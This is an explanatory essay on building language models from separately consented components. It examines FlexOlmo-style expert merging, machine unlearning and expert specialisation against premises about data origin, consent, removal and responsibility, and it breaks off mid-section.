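# AI models built from separately consented components: data origin, consent, removal and responsibility

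## What it means to build a model from separate components

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. Developers normally pool all their text, including web pages, books and computer code, and train one set of parameters on it. After training, nobody can tell which parameters came from whose text or easily remove a single source from the model.

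An alternative design keeps the data sources apart by having each data owner train a separate component, or let someone else train it. A component is a set of parameters that developers can train, store and switch on or off as a unit. The base is the set of parameters that all the components rely on, usually a model already trained on public text. A contributor is anyone who supplies a component or the data used to train it. Data subjects are the people the data describe, who are often not the contributors. A configuration is a particular choice of components run together with the base.

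Suppose a public institute trains a base model on openly available text. A hospital contributes a component trained on its discharge letters, and a newspaper contributes one trained on its archive. A code host, which stores other people's software projects, contributes one trained on its customers' private repositories. Such data are rarely pooled. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) discusses health records, news and private code as examples of text that law, licences or access rules restrict. Each of the three components can be on or off, so the institute has eight possible configurations. A clinic's software team might run the hospital and code components together and leave the newspaper off. The patients in the letters are data subjects, though they contributed nothing themselves and may never have heard of the model.

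### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. These models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table. In an example from *LLM Architecture Survey* (2026), "The cat sat on" becomes four tokens and then four vectors of 768 numbers each.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For the vector at "sat", it computes a weight for each token so far, perhaps a large one for "cat", and uses the weights to average the information from those positions. The feed-forward network processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, so that $\mathrm{FFN}(x) =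 W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so each token has a running sum that builds up from layer to layer. After the last layer, the program turns that sum into a probability for every possible next token. Models have many such layers, and DeepSeek V3 has 61. The feed-forward networks typically hold a large share of all the parameters (Raschka, 2025).

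A new component is easy to attach because it only has to add a term to the running sum. The sum also means that the components are never entirely separate while the model runs, because each later layer receives the terms from every active component already mixed together.

### Why removal means retraining

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step a great many times. The program takes a batch of text $B_t$, measures how badly the current parameters $\theta_t$ predict it (the loss $L$), computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction in which the loss rises, and moves every parameter a little the other way:

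$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. This formula makes it impossible to isolate one owner's share afterwards, for two reasons. First, the gradient has an entry for practically every parameter, so a single newspaper article slightly changes the whole network. Second, the program computes the gradient at $\theta_t$, which is the product of all earlier batches. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that every update after the article therefore implicitly depends on it, even an update computed from a batch containing only computer code. Logging the article's own update and subtracting it later would not help much, because without the article all the later updates would have been different too.

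The scale of training makes the problem worse. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, processed about 4.2 million tokens per update and 5.93 trillion tokens in its main training stage, or roughly 1.4 million updates. A thousand-token article would make up about one part in four thousand of a single update.

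Ordinary training produces something like separate parts within a network, divided by type of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that mattered most to each of 46 tasks in six models. Two tasks from the same domain, such as arithmetic and logic, shared 12.9% of those neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Disabling one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by only 2.5% elsewhere. The study did not look at where the data came from. Textbooks, web forums and spreadsheets from thousands of owners presumably all helped shape the neurons that do arithmetic, and switching those neurons off would remove a skill without removing anybody's data.

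The remaining option is to retrain the model from random parameters without the newspaper's articles. Bourtoule and colleagues treat this as proof that the data are gone. The one shortcut they allow is to restart from a copy of the parameters saved before the model trained on any of the articles. If a source's documents are scattered throughout the training run, that copy would have to be a very early one. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days from the start of training to its finished version on 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at 2.75 million dollars. If each retraining run took that long, a developer who received one removal request a month would receive another before the run ended.

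Some methods can correct a finished model with less computation than retraining. However, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved for linear models that corrections using only the data to be removed cannot in general be relied on to match retraining, and they observed the same problem in language models. The result does not cover methods that prepare for removal during training, such as building a model from separate components. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes splitting up the data as impractical once a model has been trained and deployed, so this preparation has to come first.

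### Three ways to make a component

The first way uses a mixture-of-experts, a network that replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, the experts. A small extra layer, the router, computes a score $r_i(x)$ for each expert $E_i$ from the token's vector $x$. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $p_i(x)$ that it derives from the scores:

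$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\,k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

According to Raschka, DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs nine of them on each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Developers adopted this design to save computation. They normally train the router and all the experts together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to a particular data source. To make an expert a separate component, a contributor trains it on one body of data while the base model stays fixed. The router then needs a row of numbers for the new expert, and switching the expert off means deleting it and its row.

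An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a contributor trains while the whole base model stays fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. The hospital could keep its adapter as a separate file, and the institute could load it for one user and leave it out for the next. An adapter has no router of its own, so once loaded it acts on every token. If two adapters are loaded on the same matrix, both products are added, giving $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$.

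Merging starts from complete models. Each contributor takes a copy of the base, with parameters $\theta_0$, and continues to train all of it on their own data, which yields $\theta_i$. The difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ is the task vector, and it is this stored difference that counts as the component. In the simplest scheme the institute adds the task vectors back to the base with chosen weights $\lambda_i$:

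$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Merging produces one ordinary model that takes no more computation to run than any of the models merged into it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why the common starting point matters so much. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one network and unit 17 in another trained from different random starting values may do unrelated jobs, in which case their average does neither. Copies of the same base model keep their units lined up. The task vectors cannot be recovered from the merged parameters alone, so if the institute discards them, it no longer has separate components.

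### Modules before neural networks

People were dividing complicated things into parts they could handle one at a time long before language models. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions among parts are weak but not negligible. Its example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature while the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. Simon noted that economies fit this description less well because consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. A shared base model is linked to the components built on it in much the same way.

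A decade later the software engineer Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how a program should be divided into modules. He divided a small indexing program in two ways. When each module was a step in the processing, changing how the program stored its lines of text meant changing every module. When each module hid one design decision, the same change affected only one module. Parnas treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", and he opened by quoting a 1970 textbook in which Gouthier and Pont wrote that engineers could test each module independently and trace errors back to specific modules.

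Advocates of separate components make both promises for neural networks too, where they are harder to keep. Parnas's modules connect through interfaces that a programmer wrote down, while the newspaper's expert and the hospital's connect through a vector of several thousand numbers whose meaning nobody specified.

### The argument in five premises

People who favour the design usually have several benefits in mind at once. They want to conclude that the people whose data went into such a model keep control of it, and that somebody is responsible for what it does. This conclusion depends on five premises.

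1. Origin: only a component's own data and a legitimate shared base shaped its parameters.
2. Consent: someone entitled to agree to this use of the data did agree to it.
3. Removal: taking the component out leaves the model as if nobody had ever used its data.
4. Checking: tests of the components show how the combined model will behave.
5. Responsibility: people can trace a harmful output to a component, and from there to someone who must answer for it.

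The first premise contains a technical condition, isolation, which means that a component's data influenced only that component's parameters. The word "legitimate" in the premise is also important. If the institute's public text included pirated copies of the newspaper's articles, those articles would still influence the base that all the components share, even if the newspaper's own component were perfectly isolated.

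Consent depends on what people and institutions agreed to, and inspecting a model's parameters cannot show whether they did. The hospital holds its patients' discharge letters and the code host stores its customers' programs, but holding the data does not necessarily give them the right to agree on those people's behalf. Even a person entitled to agree may have agreed to a different use, such as medical research rather than a commercial writing assistant.

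Bourtoule and colleagues give an exact standard for removal. Because training involves chance, they compare distributions of possible models, and they require the distribution from training followed by removal to be identical to the distribution from training without the data. This standard concerns the data's influence, and many people who ask for removal want something more. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates undoing the effect of particular examples from erasing everything a model can do with the subject of those examples. With the newspaper's component off, the model may still give a good account of an election the newspaper covered, because other sources covered it too. Premise 3 allows this, so a patient who wants the model to know nothing about her is asking for more than the premise offers.

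The fourth premise matters because each added component doubles the number of configurations. Three components give eight, and a developer can test them all. Twenty give more than a million. Checking the components separately would avoid most of that testing, but it is enough only where there is little interaction, meaning behaviour of a configuration that differs from what the components' separate effects would predict. Suppose the hospital's component never volunteers a patient's name, and the code component writes harmless programs. Together they might produce a working script with a real patient's name in its sample data. Simon thought this sort of difficulty typical of complex systems, where even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may find it hard to infer how the whole behaves.

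That script is also a hard case for premise 5, because the hospital's component supplied the name, the code host's component supplied the context in which it appeared, and the institute chose to run the two components together.

Some of the premises can hold without the others, but removal (premise 3) depends almost entirely on origin. Let $D_i$ be a contributor's data and $c_i$ the component trained on them. If $c_i$ depends only on $D_i$ and the base, and the rule for combining components does not depend on $D_i$, then removing $c_i$ leaves nothing in the model that $D_i$ influenced, so premise 3 holds. This inference fails if a router was tuned on everyone's data or if the base was already trained on $D_i$.

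Whether the patients can consent to one component separately depends on the data's origin, but whether they consented at all does not. Without isolation, agreeing to the hospital's component means agreeing to some influence on the entire model. Origin also depends on consent, because part of what makes a base legitimate is that its own data came with permission or needed none. A right to withdraw consent later is useful only to the extent that premise 3 holds.

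The first three premises, on origin, consent and removal, do not imply premise 4, on checking. Components can be isolated, properly agreed to and cleanly removable and still combine badly, perhaps especially if they were never trained together. Premise 5, on responsibility, depends on nearly all the others. Tracing an output to a component requires the components' effects to be separable, which interaction prevents. Tracing the component to particular data requires knowing the data's origin. Tracing it to a person requires a record of who supplied and agreed to what, and a legal or moral rule that makes that person answerable. If premise 4 fails because the components interact, the first three premises can still hold, but outputs can no longer be traced to components as premise 5 requires.

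## Components trained apart on their owners' data

Premise 1, on origin, is strongest when data owners each train a component of the model on their own computers and never pool their text. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo, released in July 2025, for this situation.

### What isolation requires

Let $D_i$ be owner $i$'s data. Let $P$ be the public material that everyone shares, meaning the public text, the base model trained on it and any public tools, and let $\omega_i$ be the random numbers used in training. Component $i$ is isolated if

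$$c_i = F(D_i, P, \omega_i)$$

for a training procedure $F$ fixed in advance. No other owner's data appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the newspaper replaced its whole archive with cookery recipes, and the hospital then repeated its own training with the same $P$ and the same random numbers. If the hospital's component is isolated, it comes out identical to the last digit.

The combined model needs a condition of its own. If $S$ is the set of components switched on, then

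$$M_S = G(P, \{c_i : i \in S\})$$

where the combining rule $G$ works only from the public material and the finished components in $S$. Clean removal (premise 3) depends on both conditions.

Isolation requires more than keeping each owner's data on its own machines. In federated learning, an older way of training on scattered data, the hospital and the newspaper also keep their text on their own machines, but a server repeatedly combines their updates into one shared model. From the second round on, each trains parameters that the other's data have already changed. Even an isolated component can still contain passages of its owner's text, a risk that Shi and colleagues examined by trying to extract training documents.

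### From Branch-Train-Merge to BTX

In 2022 Margaret Li, Suchin Gururangan and others proposed Branch-Train-Merge. Each owner copies the public model and continues to train the whole copy on its own data. When a prompt $x$ arrives, the program measures how badly each model predicts it, which gives a loss $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the losses become weights:

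$$w_i(x) = \frac{\exp(-\mathcal{L}_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\mathcal{L}_j(x)/\tau)}$$

The program then uses these weights to average the models' predictions for each next token. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2 on a prompt and the newspaper's has a loss of 3, then with $\tau = 1$ the hospital's model gets a weight of 0.73 and the newspaper's gets 0.27. A smaller $\tau$ shifts more weight to the hospital's model.

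This method already meets both conditions, since the weights depend only on the prompt and the finished models. However, it has to run several complete models side by side and combines only their final predictions. Shi and colleagues think this lack of learned connections limits what the combination can do.

BTX, or Branch-Train-MiX, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and others published in 2024, connects the models more closely. It uses the feed-forward networks from the separately trained models as experts in a single mixture-of-experts model and averages the remaining parameters, such as those for attention. It then trains the result on everyone's data combined. After this step every parameter depends on every dataset, so the earlier separate training no longer ties each expert to one owner's data. Shi and colleagues group DEMix, a 2022 design with experts for different domains of text, with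 BTX as methods that need joint training on all the data. FlexOlmo is an attempt to connect experts as well as BTX does while keeping the owners as separate as in Branch-Train-Merge.

### How FlexOlmo trains and combines experts

The public institute trains an ordinary model on public text, and the hospital downloads it. In every layer, the hospital replaces the feed-forward network with two experts that start as copies of that network. It trains one copy on its letters and keeps the other copy and the attention weights frozen. The newspaper does the same with its archive.

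The hospital's and the newspaper's experts never run together during training, but each has learned to produce useful output together with the same public expert. This is meant to make them compatible with each other too. Shi and colleagues found that when owners simply continued training on their own data, the resulting experts differed too much from one another and from the public model to merge well.

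Each layer's router is a matrix with one row per expert. The score of an expert for a token's vector $x$ is its row multiplied by $x$:

$$r(x) = W_r x, \qquad W_r = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{r}_{\text{pub}} \\ \mathbf{r}_1 \\ \vdots \\ \mathbf{r}_n \end{bmatrix}$$

The hospital sets the starting value of its row by passing 1,000 of its documents through GritLM-7B, a public model that turns a document into a single vector, and averaging the vectors. It then adjusts the row while it trains the expert. The public expert's row stays frozen for everybody, because if the hospital and the newspaper could each change it, they would measure their scores against different baselines and nobody could compare them.

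Even with a common zero point there is a difficulty. In training, the hospital's row only has to outscore the public row on the hospital's own text. A great many rows would do that, including some that also score highly on newspaper articles or computer code. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number $b_i$ to the score of each private expert, which now outscores the public one only where

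$$\mathbf{r}_i \cdot x + b_i > \mathbf{r}_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

This moves the boundary closer to the hospital's own kind of text. Ideally, the row then separates hospital text from all other text, not just from general web text.

The institute merges the experts without further training by placing them side by side in each layer and stacking their rows into one matrix. The merged layer then runs like any other mixture-of-experts layer, with the weights $p_i(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i$. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials.

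As an example of such a decision with invented numbers, suppose that $x = (1, 2, 0)$, two experts run at a time, and every private expert has a bias of −0.5. Real vectors in FlexOlmo have 4,096 entries.

| Expert | Router row | Row times $x$ | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hospital | (0.2, 1.2, 0) | 2.6 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Newspaper | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
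| Code host | (0.1, 0.1, 1.5) | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The hospital's expert and the public expert run. A softmax over their scores gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Without the biases, the newspaper's expert would have run instead of the public expert, with a score of 1.8 against 1.5, although nobody trained the newspaper's row to handle medical text.

If the institute deletes the hospital's expert and its row, no remaining number in the layer has to change. The other three scores stay the same, so the public expert and the newspaper's expert run, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

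### Scores with seven simulated owners

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text. They prepared seven datasets to stand in for closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and posts from the discussion site Reddit. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters, but only about 20 billion are active on any token because four of the eight experts run at a time. Running more than four did not further improve its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

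Across 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4. Branch-Train-Merge, the best of the earlier merging methods, averaged 47.6, and FlexOlmo averaged 52.4. Without an optional final adjustment of the router, FlexOlmo scored 51.3. Models specialised on a single closed set averaged between 29.5 and 41.8 when run alone, lower than the public model.

| Tasks | Public model | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo, router not adjusted | FlexOlmo |
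|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | 35.7 | 44.3 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Average of all eleven groups | 42.4 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report a headline improvement of 41% over the public model, but they do not show how they calculated it, and it does not match their averages. The average rises from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%, and in a smaller test with four sets it rises from 36.9 to 47.8, or about 30%. Averaging the percentage gains of the eleven groups gives roughly 190%, because programming rises more than fifteenfold from near zero. The other headline figure, a 10.1% advantage over Branch-Train-Merge, does match the averages.

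The gains are also uneven. Just over half of the ten-point rise comes from mathematics and programming, which the public model could barely do. The experiment therefore shows most clearly that an owner can supply an ability the public model lacks. On the nine multiple-choice tests that the public model already handled well, the combined model scored 70.8, only 2.1 points above the public model's 68.7.

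The four-set test, with public text, mathematics, educational text and code, best indicates how much separate training lowers performance. For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts on all four sets pooled. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, which was enough to get through half the data, it scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo's 47.8. With all the data and about twice the computation, it scored 51.5. The public model scored 36.9, so FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the improvement that unrestricted training achieved with the same data. Each subtask had only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or so may not mean much.

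In the same test, Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method. FlexOlmo scored 46.7 without the final router adjustment, 45.8 without the bias as well, and 44.4 when the rows also started from random numbers. Random starting values left the rows of different experts very similar, so the router had little basis for distinguishing the experts. Training the experts without the frozen public expert lowered scores much more. The average fell to 38.8, below the 39.6 achieved by simply averaging the parameters of the separate models, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. The shared base thus makes separately trained components usable together, which limits how independent of it they can be.

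The recipe also improved a stronger model. Shi and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, after 4 trillion tokens of training and built a public expert, a mathematics expert and a code expert from it. The combined model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, which was trained with the same amount of computation. The combined model takes 2.5 times as much computation to run.

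Whether FlexOlmo beats simpler merging seems to depend on the data. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) rebuilt FlexOlmo with small adapters and one active expert per token. On three sets of commonsense questions, with an 8-billion-parameter language model, FlexOlmo scored 77.46, behind Branch-Train-Merge at 79.79 and plain parameter averaging at 80.51. On photographs of pets and flowers and on satellite images, with the larger of two image models, FlexOlmo led with 93.53, ahead of Branch-Train-Merge at 91.75 and averaging at 79.42. Models trained on similar kinds of question probably stay close enough together for averaging to work, unlike models trained on images as different as pet photographs and satellite images.

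### Where one owner's data reach another's component

Before the optional router adjustment, FlexOlmo meets both conditions for isolation. The hospital's expert and its router rows depend only on the hospital's text, the public model, GritLM-7B and chance, and merging only places finished parts side by side. GritLM-7B has its own training data, so it must count as part of the shared base, and its origin should be checked along with the rest of that base.

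Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, rewrite the Reddit posts as academic questions and answers. In a separate check, the rewriting raised a model's MMLU score from 62% to 66%. But the Reddit expert therefore learned partly from text written by a model whose training data OpenAI has not published. A hospital that used a commercial model to tidy up its letters would bring unknown sources into its component in the same way, and this could go unnoticed even if the merging were perfectly isolated.

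The optional adjustment, called router tuning, breaks isolation at a different step. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish 250,000 of its own documents from 250,000 public ones, then selects the public documents that the classifier rates as most similar to the owner's. After merging, the institute trains all the router rows together on 5 billion tokens of these selections and general public text. No closed document leaves its owner, but the closed data still affect the other owners' router rows.

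The hospital's data can affect the newspaper's row in two ways. First, the hospital's classifier selects public pages based on what is in the hospital's letters. If it picks out thousands of pages about kidney transplants, the newspaper's row then trains on those pages. Second, the hospital's expert is running while the institute tunes the newspaper's row. The gradient for that row depends on what the expert computes, so some influence would remain even if the institute picked the public pages at random. Deleting the hospital's expert and row after tuning therefore does not remove the effect of the hospital's data on the newspaper's row.

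The channel is narrow, at about a million numbers (eight rows of 4,096 in each of 32 layers) in a model of 37 billion. An institute that promises isolation can close it by leaving out tuning, which raised the average score by only 1.1 points in both tests and lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. If it does tune, it can keep the untuned rows on file and, whenever a contributor leaves, retune from those rows without that contributor's expert and selections.

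Jiang and colleagues instead give up more isolation for accuracy. They argue that FlexOlmo selects many near-duplicates because it picks public documents by similarity alone. Using their more varied selection in FlexOlmo raised its score on their language test from 77.46 to 79.78, and their full method reached 81.59. However, the last stage of the full method trains both the experts and the router on all owners' selections combined, so each component ends up depending on every owner's data. The list of selected documents also depends on the private data, because the algorithm ranks documents with a classifier trained on those data. Jiang and colleagues are therefore wrong that the list carries no private information because all the documents are public.

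Owners can also improve the router without seeing anything of each other's data. Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DistMoE*, worked on models that answer questions about images, with five public datasets playing the owners. They start from the fact that the router's weights add up to one, which allows them to write a layer's output as the public expert's output plus a correction from each private expert:

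$$o = h_{\text{pub}} + \sum_m \alpha_m \Delta_m, \qquad \Delta_m = h_m - h_{\text{pub}}$$

Here $h_m$ is the output of owner $m$'s expert and $\alpha_m$ is its weight. An expert with large corrections $\Delta_m$ can dominate the result even when its router weight is modest. After FlexOlmo-style training with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, the largest expert's corrections were about 1.58 times the size of the smallest's. Singha and colleagues have each owner adjust the router rows and a linear layer placed after the expert in a second, lighter round of training on its own data and 19,000 public examples. After this round, the ratio fell to 1.02, and accuracy rose from 62.77 to 66.34 on science questions and from 54.84 to 56.53 on GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures.

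They also measured how much a router gains from pooled private data. (They describe FlexOlmo as pooling private data for router tuning, but its published recipe uses only public text.) With a smaller language model, FlexOlmo scored 54.26 on GQA without tuning and 56.66 after tuning the router on 10,000 private examples from each owner. The local method, in which each owner calibrates on their own data, scored 55.35, so it achieved a little under half of the gain from pooling.

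In Singha and colleagues' method, each owner adjusts its own copy of the public expert's row in the router, and the simplest way to merge the copies is to average them. The averaged row then depends on every owner's data, even after one owner's expert is removed. Singha and colleagues also tried setting the public score to zero and giving each private expert the difference between its score and its owner's public score, $z_m(x) = g_m(x) - g_{\text{pub},m}(x)$, to preserve the balance that each owner had learned between the two experts. Accuracy rose from 80.50 to 82.19 on one benchmark and fell from 41.87 to 41.34 on another. In this version each private expert's score depends on only its owner's data, so the router is isolated again.

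### Smaller experts and the Danish project

A full-size FlexOlmo expert has 4.33 billion parameters. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, asked whether every contributor needs that many. They took six of the finished FlexOlmo experts (the educational one is not public) and subtracted the public expert's weights from each, which left the difference $\Delta_i = W_i - W_0$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes such a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. Keeping only the $r$ largest gives

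$$\Delta_i \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top = B_i A_i$$

which has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank $r$. The procedure uses nothing but the owner's expert and the public one, so an adapter extracted from an isolated expert is isolated too.

Pirchert and colleagues then chose each expert's rank by how well the expert did on nine multiple-choice tests when paired with the public expert. The ranks ranged from 1 for news to 2,048 for mathematics. The resulting model has 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion, and with four experts active it averaged 47.18, against 45.46 for the full-size version. The best rank was typically 4 for academic knowledge but above 2,048 for multi-step reasoning. Above 2,048, an adapter takes up more space than the expert it replaces. Mathematics was the only expert whose average fell when they shrank it, by 1.3%.

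The average covers six groups of general tests and leaves out the news, poetry, programming, mathematics and science tests that Shi and colleagues used to measure what the closed data contributed. A rank-1 adapter can barely change the public model, so if it beats the full news expert on multiple-choice questions, that may only mean that it does less harm to the public model's existing abilities. The public model alone averages about 47.5 on the same six groups, based on the scores that Shi and colleagues reported. The two teams' evaluations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to believe that the small adapters kept most of what the experts had learned about news or fiction. Pirchert and colleagues also chose the ranks using tests that count towards the final average, which favours their model slightly.

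They did this work for Danish Foundation Models, which builds open language models for Danish. According to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies that would benefit most from such models often hold data they cannot share. Many of FlexOlmo's designers work at Ai2, which had no part in the Danish research. The project wants users to download only the experts they need, perhaps for a few languages and subjects, and run them on their own hardware. Full-size experts made that impractical as the number of contributors grew. So far the Danish team has shown that it can shrink experts that Ai2 had already trained on stand-in data. Ai2 mentions no hospital or public body that has trained an expert on its own closed records.

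### Real owners and larger models

All the owners in these experiments were simulated. Shi and colleagues held all seven closed sets themselves, so they could clean them to the same standard, use the same settings for every expert and choose the recipe based on how the merged model performed. A hospital and a newspaper that cannot see each other's data would have to agree on the recipe in advance and trust each other to follow it. If one expert disrupted the others, only its owner could inspect the data behind it.

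The simulated sets were also more similar to the public text than real closed data might be. An automatic classifier extracted the news and creative writing from the same web crawl as the public set, and presumably left some news articles in the public set. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without the news expert, and the full FlexOlmo model scored 80.7, so the result is weak evidence of how much an owner with unfamiliar material could add. Hospital discharge letters full of abbreviations might bring larger gains, or they might require changes to the attention layers, which FlexOlmo keeps frozen.

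The training a contributor must do looks manageable for a large institution. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took 512 processors three days. At the same rate, training on 50 billion tokens would take one processor about 77 days, or 77 processors one day. The actual time would be somewhat longer because two experts run at once. The owner also needs staff who can do this work, and with less than a few billion tokens of text, training would have to repeat the same documents many times.

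The models are small by current standards, and it is unclear how the gap to unrestricted training would change with a larger base. A stronger public model might leave less for the owners' data to add. It would also have trained on more public text, which makes it harder to rule out that the text included someone's closed documents.

The merged model also grows with every contributor. At 4.33 billion parameters each, twenty full-size experts and the public model come to about 94 billion parameters, and a hundred come to about 440 billion. The computation per token can stay the same if only four experts run, but the institute still has to keep all the experts in memory. Each new contributor also adds router rows, and training never compares their scores with those of the other private experts. The bias was enough to control this problem with seven private experts, the most that Shi and colleagues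 tested.

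## Separating data inside a single training run

Data sources stay separate when each owner trains its own component, but many developers already hold all their text in one place and would prefer to train once. Suppose the public institute has bought copies of the newspaper's archive and the code host's repositories and mixes them with its public text. It might still arrange the training so that it can later switch off what the model learned from the newspaper. How well this works depends on whether the institute wants to remove an ability or the influence of particular articles.

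### Experts in an ordinary mixture

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, only the few experts that run on a token learn from it directly. If all medical text went to the same few experts, the institute could treat them as a removable medical component. Researchers who looked for this pattern in open models reached conflicting conclusions.

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) found some strong specialists in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which run on each token. If subject made no difference, each expert would receive 12.5% of the tokens from every kind of text, but one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from scientific papers. Mixtral, an earlier model with eight experts per layer, showed almost no such preferences, possibly because its developers started all the experts as copies of one trained network. *What Gets Activated* (Hu,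 Li and colleagues, 2026) judged Mixtral more specialised than two other models, though it too found that only a minority of experts strongly preferred one subject. Its judgement about Mixtral is hard to follow because it relies on experts with unusually low scores, while the paper defines its measure so that high scores indicate specialists.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little specialisation even in OLMoE. They sorted exam questions into nine subjects and listed the experts with the largest average weights for each. When they compared the lists for two subjects, an average of about 87% of the experts on at least one list were on both, in OLMoE and in two other models. With eight experts per list, two subjects typically shared seven or all eight. But the team recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and all the questions were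 multiple choice, so the shared format may explain much of the overlap.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. The study looked at neurons, the individual units inside an expert. Within the same subject area, the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for other text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

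Broad subjects may also be the wrong categories to look for. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, based on the passages where each contributed most. Many had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of chemicals. A few came closer to covering a subject, including one for patents and legal documents.

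One expert can also have several unrelated jobs. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) sorts features of text by meaning into about 50 groups and identifies, for each expert, the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose it. An expert on a single subject should have all 20 in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

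The way routers work helps to explain this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that, because a router's scores are a matrix times the token's vector, the scores of two tokens differ by

$$W_r x - W_r x' = W_r(x - x')$$

and tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. A vector reflects the word itself and its context as well as the subject of the document, so the subject affects the routing only to the extent that it shapes the vector.

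Zhou and colleagues' measurements reconcile much of this evidence. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% by chance. The neurons that mattered to only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, and the router sent more of that text there. But those experts also contained neurons for other kinds of text. An expert can therefore receive an unusually large amount of medical text without being devoted to medicine, and switching it off would damage other abilities too.

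### EMO and the shared pool

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training so that experts would form usable groups. They made each document use a limited pool of experts. Because the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, they did not need to label any text by subject.

For every token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, the router computes a list of probabilities $p_t$, one for each expert. The program averages these lists and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

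$$\text{pool} = \mathrm{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

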